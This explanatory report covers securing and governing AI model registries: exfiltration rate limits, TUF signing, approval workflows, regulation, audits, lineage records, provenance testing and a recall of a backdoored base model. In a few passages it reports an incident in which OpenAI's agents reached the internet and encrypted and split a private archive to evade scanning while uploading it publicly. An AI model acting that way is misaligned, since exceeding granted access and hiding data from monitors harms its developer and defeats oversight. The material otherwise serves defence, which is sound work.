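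Laboratories have since adopted parts of this advice. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on outbound data. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels in recommending how well to protect models with dangerous capabilities. After the July intrusion, OpenAI moved the weights of the research models involved into restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The existence of those copies suggests that OpenAI had not fully centralised the weights before. These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders have published little to confirm how well the controls work.

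### How long it takes to steal a model

Weights have one natural protection, which is their size. If a network lets out at most R bytes per second, a file of S bytes needs at least S/R seconds to leave. At a limit of 1 MB per second, the times vary enormously:

| File | Size | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 2 TB | 23 days |
| The same model at a quarter of the precision | 500 GB | 5.8 days |
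| The hospital's base model | 14 GB | 3.9 hours |
| The private file that the agents took in July | 731 MB | 12 minutes |
| A large adapter | 100 MB | 100 seconds |
| A small adapter | 10 MB | 10 seconds |

Twenty-three days may be long enough for a large developer to notice the theft, but only if someone is watching. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on the 8th, and the company detected suspicious activity on the 19th. An intruder sending 1 MB per second for those 11 days could have taken about 950 GB, nearly half of the 2 TB model and all of the lower-precision version.

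The limit also has to cover the whole network. If ten servers can each send 1 MB per second, the 2 TB file could leave in a little over two days. The hospital or developer should set one limit on the total data leaving the network, with an alarm that goes off well before the total reaches it. Choosing that limit is harder for developers with many users, because the model's legitimate answers use the same connections.

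Rate limits are almost useless for an adapter. To make a 10 MB file take 30 days to copy out, the hospital would have to limit its servers to about four bytes per second, and a 3,000-character summary would then take 13 minutes to reach the doctor. Restricting destinations is more practical. The hospital can allow the model server to send data only to its records system, and the registry to send data only to the model servers. Scanning outgoing files for patient data would add little protection against a careful thief. In July the agents encrypted a 16 MB private archive and split it into five parts before uploading it to a public dataset, so a scanner could not have read the contents.

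### When one central registry fails

Centralising models makes theft harder but can make other failures worse. If every server loads from one registry, an intruder who controls it may be able to alter every service at once, and no server can restart during an outage. OpenAI's package registry became unavailable on 4 July simply because of the volume of agent activity.

The hospital needs a second copy of its models on separate equipment in case of an outage. It can copy the public base model freely, but should keep only one spare copy of the adapter and guard it as closely as the original. Extra copies help little against tampering if they automatically repeat whatever the main registry contains. The servers need a check that someone in control of the registry can't change, such as a signature from a key stored elsewhere.

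On balance, a central registry is the better choice for a hospital that can properly monitor one system but not thirty, provided the registry cannot approve its own contents.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for keeping software updates safe even when an attacker controls the server that distributes them. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues set out its principles in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). Sigstore uses it to distribute its own trust root. TUF divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys, and gives every signed file a version number and an expiry date. For the imaginary hospital, the roles might look like this:

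| Role | What it signs | Who holds the keys | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many must sign | Senior staff, on devices kept offline | 1 year |
| Targets | The list of approved models and their digests | Three reviewers, any two of whom must sign | 30 days |
| Snapshot | The version number of the current approval list | The release system | 7 days |
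| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the current snapshot | An automatic online service | 1 day |

A server starts with a trusted copy of the root file and checks for a newer one. It then fetches the timestamp, which identifies the current snapshot, and the snapshot identifies the current approval list. At each step it checks the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. Finally, it downloads the model and compares its digest with the one on the list.

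The keys that sign most often have the least power. The timestamp key has to be online all day, so it is the easiest to steal, but it cannot approve a model. The root keys can replace all the others, and the hospital may need them only once or twice a year. If a reviewer loses a key, the root key holders sign a new root file that removes it, and nobody has to change the settings on each server.

### A two-of-three example

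Suppose approval list 40 contains version 2 of the hospital's summary model, which turns out to omit allergies. The reviewers sign list 41, which replaces version 2 with version 3. An attacker then gains control of the registry's storage and steals one reviewer's key.

The attacker first tries to introduce a malicious model by signing a list 42 with the stolen key. Every server rejects it because it has only one of the two required signatures. If each key has an independent 1% chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least two of the three is

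3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

which is about one thirty-fourth of the risk with a single key. The hospital can also carry on if one reviewer is ill or loses a key. Requiring both of two keys would reduce the risk of forgery further, to 0.01%, but the loss of either key would stop all approvals.

In a second attempt, a rollback attack, the attacker puts back list 40 with the snapshot and timestamp from the same day. Every signature is genuine because the reviewers did approve version 2. A server that has already seen list 41 rejects list 40 because its number is lower. A new server has no record of list 41, but it rejects the old timestamp once that has expired, so the attack can work for at most a day after the hospital publishes the new list.

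That gap matters on Kubernetes, where each new pod may start with no saved records. The hospital can close most of it by storing the highest version number any server has received where the registry's administrators cannot change it, and giving that number to each new pod.

If the attacker also steals the snapshot and timestamp keys, they can sign a fresh timestamp and snapshot that point to list 40. A new server, which has no record of a later list, will accept them until list 40 expires. If the reviewers signed that list 20 days ago, the attacker has 10 days left. A shorter expiry would give the attacker less time, but the reviewers would have to sign more often even when nothing had changed, and if they forgot, the servers would refuse to load any model.

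Expiry dates also prevent an attacker from hiding updates indefinitely. Someone who controls the storage could leave list 40 in place and never deliver list 41, so that servers keep accepting the faulty model. But list 40 expires within a day, after which the servers stop accepting new loads and staff have a reason to investigate.

TUF does not keep models secret, and it relies on the keys being independent. The 0.03% figure would be meaningless if the three reviewers kept their keys on laptops that one administrator could control remotely, or if they could sign by logging in through the same identity provider. Anyone who took over that administrator's account or the identity provider would control all three keys.

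The hospital can reduce this risk by giving each reviewer a hardware key that works only when its owner touches it, and by storing the root keys in different places. Reviewers should see the digest they are signing on a device that the registry's administrators do not manage. Even then, the hospital has to assume that an attacker will not compromise its administrators, its identity provider and enough of its key holders at the same time.

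## How registries are governed and audited

A rushed approval or a forgotten exception can make an unsuitable model available to doctors even if nobody attacks the registry. Organisations guard against this by setting rules for who may approve, suspend or retire a model, and by auditing whether staff and servers comply.

### From request to retirement

The imaginary hospital could give every version of a model one of six states:

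| State | What servers may do | Who moves a version into this state |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Nothing, because the hospital has no files yet | Any member of staff, who names the source and the intended use |
| Quarantined | Only the isolated test computer may load it | The reviewer who downloads it |
| Approved for a stated use | Production servers may load it for that use | Two reviewers, neither of whom submitted it |
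| Deployed | At least one server is running it | The release team |
| Suspended | No server may load it while staff investigate | Any reviewer or senior doctor, acting alone |
| Retired | No server may load it again, but the hospital keeps the record | The model's owner, with a reviewer's agreement |

The registry should take a version's "deployed" status from the servers' own reports, because staff who enter it by hand will sooner or later forget to update it. A suspended version should return to service only through a new approval. Otherwise, an administrator under pressure could lift the suspension without anyone examining the fault.

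Sometimes an organisation needs a model before the tests are complete. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers the statistical models US banks use, calls for validation before first use but allows earlier use when the need is urgent. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The hospital might let two wards use a partly tested model for 14 days, with a doctor checking every summary against the notes.

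The end date has to take effect automatically. When the 14 days are over, the registry should remove the model from the approved list, and the deployment system should stop any server still running it, because a server that has already loaded the model can keep running it after it is removed from the list. Someone other than the requester should decide on any extension. The registry should also count extensions, because a model on its sixth extension has in effect been approved without passing the tests.

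### Why the submitter should not approve

The person who submits a model usually wants to use it, and may have spent weeks preparing it. If they misunderstood how doctors record allergies in their notes, they will probably make the same mistake when they judge the test results.

Bank regulators use the term "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve describes as critical analysis by people with enough expertise to judge the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. Many reviewers lack one of these. For example, a ward manager may be independent but unable to assess a tokenizer, and a junior data scientist may spot a fault in the head of department's model but not report it.

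Independence is the hardest of the three for a small hospital, where the only people who understand the model may share an office. The hospital could exchange reviews with another hospital. But a second name on an approval does not prove that anyone challenged the model, and under the same guidance the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure. An auditor can look for signs of rigour. If a reviewer has approved all 60 models submitted, each within five minutes of receiving the test report, those approvals do not amount to independent review.

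### What official guidance advises

The most direct official advice is joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The guidance, updated in March 2026, recommends a registry of specific model versions that an organisation has "verified, tested, and approved for use". It also recommends contracts that require suppliers to report security incidents, and a plan for responding to incidents in the AI supply chain. Each organisation decides which measures to adopt.

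The bank guidance, issued in April 2026, replaces a 2011 text known as SR 11-7. It describes an effective inventory as having enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together, including their reliance on the same data or assumptions. A registry suits this purpose because it can show, for example, that five applications use the same base model and could all fail at once.

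The Federal Reserve states that its model risk guidance, SR 26-2, is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for failing to follow it. Supervisors may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover a language model that a bank uses to summarise documents. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about both technologies. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described this request as planned.

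The US standards agency NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline for predictive systems, such as those that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST proposes including AI components in an organisation's baseline configuration, the agreed set of components and settings against which staff judge later changes. The possible controls it lists include restrictions on who may make changes, event logs, integrity checks and provenance. NIST also warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour, as changing an adapter's scaling factor does.

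NIST planned to publish its first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and final versions in 2027, with a separate volume on generative AI. In October it renamed the project after an executive order required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the January outline as the latest draft.

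### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require organisations to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained models.

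The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so these duties would matter to the imaginary hospital if its emergency department used the model to rank patients by urgency. Summarising notes is not on the list, though software that counts as a medical device can be high-risk under a separate rule.

Neither duty applies to these systems yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The obligations for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review notes that the previous date was 2 August 2026 and that the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, was postponed separately to 2 August 2028.

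The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to calling for a registry. Under it, developers of the most advanced models would keep an internal record of every device and location that holds their unreleased weights. The record is meant to help protect those copies from theft and need not show which versions anyone has approved. This provision also does not apply to a hospital that only runs someone else's open-weight model.

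None of these texts obliges the hospital to keep a private registry, but a registry can supply much of the evidence they call for:

| Duty or recommendation | Status | What a registry can show | What needs another record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs under the AI Act | Law, not yet applicable | Which versions were available to the system, and when | What happened during each use |
| Cybersecurity under the AI Act | Law, not yet applicable | Digests, signatures and admission tests | Attacks on the running system |
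| Bank model inventory | Guidance, excluding generative AI | Owners, approved uses and shared base models | How well each model's predictions match real outcomes |
| NIST's proposed controls | Draft outline for predictive AI | Approved configurations and changes to them | Security of the surrounding network |
| Joint advice on approved versions | Guidance | Approvals and the tests behind them | Whether servers load only those versions |

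### What an auditor can test

An auditor can confirm that servers are running approved models only by examining the servers. In the basic test, the auditor computes the digests of the base model, adapter and chat template on each running server, records the scaling factor, and looks for an approval of that exact combination. An unapproved combination may be the work of an intruder or a colleague's experiment. An expired approval usually means that somebody missed an update.

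For at least some servers, the auditor should copy the model files and hash them on a separate computer rather than rely on the server's own report, since an intruder who controls a server can make it report any digest. This checks the files on disk. To check the weights in memory, the auditor needs a tool that hashes them there or an attestation from trusted hardware.

Next, the auditor can sample approvals and trace each one to its evidence. The digest on the test report should match the approved version, the tests should come before the approval, and the submitter should not be among the approvers. If 10 of a large organisation's 200 approvals are defective, a random sample of 25 has about a 75% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 97% chance. A hospital with 30 approvals should check them all.

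The auditor should also try to break the rules, with permission and with harmless models. One attempt should use a suspended version whose signature is still valid. Others might use an unsigned model or combine the approved base model with an unapproved adapter. The server should refuse every attempt, record it and alert someone, because a real attacker could keep trying if nobody notices.

To find models that the registry doesn't list, the auditor has to start from the computers, because a sample drawn from the registry can't include them. Safetensors and GGUF files have recognisable structures, so a program can find them on disks even if someone has renamed them. Lists of the programs using each GPU may reveal an undeclared model server, and firewall records may show downloads from public hubs. Invoices are useful too, since a department that pays for an outside AI service may be sending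 patient notes to a model with no local files.

### Logs that administrators cannot rewrite

All of these tests depend on records, and a registry administrator who controls the only log could approve a model alone and delete the entry before an audit.

The registry should immediately copy each new log entry to a system run by different people, where the registry's administrators can add entries but not change or delete them. If someone later rewrites an entry in the registry, the copy preserves the original text, which a root hash held by an outside auditor cannot do. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends tamper-evident logging for stored models.

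A separate log protects entries only after they arrive. An intruder who controls the registry can stop it from recording an event, so the auditor should compare logs from systems with different administrators. The comparison adds little if the same person administers every system. If a server's log contains a digest that the registry never recorded as downloaded, the model came from elsewhere or the registry's log is incomplete. Comparing the number of loads with the number of downloads is misleading, because servers often reload a model from a local copy.

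### Bills of materials and lineage records

When a model turns out to be unsafe, an organisation needs to know everything that was built from it. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI system. For the hospital's summary service, it would list the base model, the adapter, the chat template, the serving software and a reference to the training notes. A lineage record shows how one artifact became another, for example which release of a quantizer converted the 14 GB model into a 4-bit copy.

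In their joint guidance, the cyber security agencies advise organisations to require these bills from suppliers and maintain their own. The Coalition for Secure AI wants the documentation to cover the components of components as well. It also proposes a manifest of training data that records each source's version, origin and checksum, and how it was processed. A hospital could use this information to discover that its supplier had built a medical model on a base model that another developer had already withdrawn.

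A bill of materials is only as reliable as the person or program that wrote it. A hospital can check the digest of any file it holds, but it can't check a supplier's statement that the training data contained no stolen records. Two suppliers may also use different names for the same base model. A digest identifies only exact copies, so the registry also needs to record which original each modified copy came from.

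### How Atlas records training automatically

Staff who write lineage records by hand can forget steps or invent them. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that produces signed records while the training software runs. At the hospital, it would record the training of an adapter as follows:

1. A program beside the training software computes a digest of every input, including the base model and the patient notes.
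2. A verification service checks who signed each input's record, whether the digest is the expected one, and whether the input's own history meets the hospital's rules.
3. The training runs inside a protected hardware environment, which attests to the software in use.
4. The program computes the adapter's digest and signs a record that links it to the inputs, the software and the settings.
5. The record goes into a transparency log.

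Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace an adapter back through earlier stages. Altering an old record would break its link to the later ones.

The prototype used Intel TDX and Kubeflow, a common tool for running machine-learning pipelines. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT (an early language model) and a family of models that rank search results. Atlas made training less than 8% slower in every case. If the hospital's monthly training run takes ten hours, Atlas would add less than 48 minutes. Caching and parallel processing reduced verification time by up to half.

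The researchers call these performance tests preliminary. They base their case for Atlas's security on its design and report no attempted attacks. They also note that extending hardware attestation to GPUs, which are used to train most large models, was difficult. Atlas assumes that the hardware, the log service and the people who verify the records are trustworthy. It can prove that a run used a particular set of notes, but if someone poisoned the notes before the first record, the poisoning will not show up in Atlas's records.

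An employee could also train an adapter on a computer without Atlas. The hospital can refuse to register any internally trained adapter that lacks an Atlas record, but this doesn't stop someone from running the adapter outside the registry.

### Detecting undeclared descent

Statistical tests can sometimes identify a model's parent when the records are missing or false. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that fine-tuned models usually continue to resemble the model they came from. Their test needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. It uses T short, random prompts whose next word is hard to guess, and calculates

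μ = (number of prompts on which both models choose the same next token) / T

Separately released models can often choose the same token, so a fixed threshold for μ would not work. In one benchmark, the most similar pair did so on 64% of 1,000 prompts. The test therefore also compares the suspect model with controls, which are similar models that are not its parents. The suspect counts as a descendant of the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with any control.

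Suppose a model found on a hospital workstation agrees with the recalled base model on 62% of 1,000 prompts, and with its closest control on 45%. The gap is about 7.6 times the standard error, far too large to be due to chance. If the figures were 47% and 45%, the gap would be only 0.9 times the standard error, and the test would be inconclusive. Comparing the suspect with many controls makes a false result more likely, so the researchers require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, to limit the overall risk of such an error to 5%.

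Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of Hugging Face models, using the test to pick the parent from the whole collection. Precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of real descendants it identified.

| Models tested | Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 descendants, 1–4 billion weights | 500 | 100% | 81% |
| 100 descendants, 1–4 billion weights | 1,000 | 99% | 86% |
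| 100 descendants, 1–4 billion weights | 2,000 | 98% | 89% |
| 383 descendants, under 1 billion weights | 500 | 95% | 56% |
| 383 descendants, under 1 billion weights | 1,000 | 94% | 68% |
| 383 descendants, under 1 billion weights | 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts picks up fainter resemblances, so the test finds more real descendants but also flags more unrelated models that happen to be alike. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and programming. A hospital testing a medical model should therefore include other medical models among its controls.

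In a recall, the hospital already knows which parent model it is looking for. When the researchers tested this case, precision was close to 100%, but the share of descendants found stayed about the same, so the hospital could still miss one or two out of ten. The hospital's base model is also larger than any in the tests, which did not include models whose origin had been deliberately disguised.

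If the hospital has the suspect model's files, it can compare the weights directly. This is probably a better check than the prompt test because light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. The prompt test is more useful for a vendor's service, where the hospital can see only the answers.

### A recall at the hospital

Suppose the hospital is running version 9 of its summary service. At 9:00 on a Monday, the developer of the base model announces that the model contains a backdoor. A reviewer suspends the base model's digest, and the registry automatically suspends every artifact whose lineage includes it.

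| Artifact | How staff find it | Where it is | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 14 GB model | The digest in the announcement | Registry and one test server | Block loading and stop the server |
| 4-bit copy | The conversion record lists the original as its input | Four ward servers | Stop the servers and clear their local copies |
| Adapter | Its record names the base model | The same four servers | Suspend it, since it fits only the recalled model |
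| Merged copy of the base model and adapter | The merge record lists both | One spare server | Block loading and stop the server |
| Researcher's fine-tuned copy | No record; a disk search and a comparison of weights | One workstation | Disconnect the workstation and investigate |

A search for the original digest alone would have found only the test server, because the 4-bit and merged copies have their own digests. Staff can connect those copies to the announcement only because someone recorded the conversions.

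Suspending the model in the registry does not stop the ward servers, which already have it in memory. Staff must cut off requests to those servers and shut them down. They must also clear or block the copies cached on each machine so that a restarted server cannot load one. The hospital should keep one copy of each suspended file in isolated storage as evidence.

Versions 6 to 9 all use the unsafe base model and differ only in their adapters, so version 8 is not a safe replacement. The most recent version with a different base is version 5. Staff need to restore everything approved as part of that version, including its adapter and chat template.

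They also need to check why version 5 went out of use. If it missed allergies, the hospital would be replacing one danger with another. Its adapter may also have been trained on notes from patients whose data the hospital has since had to delete. If either problem applies, doctors should write summaries themselves until a new version is ready. Otherwise, a reviewer can repeat the main tests, renew the approval and start the servers.

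The hospital still has to deal with the summaries the unsafe model wrote. If each summary carries the digest of the combination that produced it, staff can list the affected patients and ask doctors to check their records, beginning with patients still in treatment. Without the digest, staff would have to compare each summary's time with the servers' start-up logs.

An auditor can rehearse a recall by declaring a harmless test model unsafe and timing how long staff take to find and stop every copy. The auditor should hide one unregistered copy beforehand, because a rehearsal that uses only registered copies will make the records look more complete than they are.

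### Evidence that governance works

No published study appears to compare AI security incidents at organisations with and without a registry or approval process. The joint guidance cites surveys in which most organisations reported AI-related data leaks and several reported poisoned data, but it does not report how those organisations governed their models. The Federal Reserve calls model inventories common practice among banks but gives no figures on whether they prevent losses. The case for registries therefore rests on reasoning about how failures happen and on technical tests of individual controls.

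A simple comparison of incident counts across organisations could mislead, because an organisation that audits its servers will discover incidents that others never notice. It is more useful for an organisation to track its own results, such as the share of running models that match an approval and the time a rehearsed recall takes.

Both measures are still reliable only if the organisation has found all its models and staff do not bypass the process. A 10 MB adapter on a personal laptop may never appear in a record. The hospital should also measure how long reviewers take to decide on a request, because staff who expect to wait six weeks have a strong reason not to ask.
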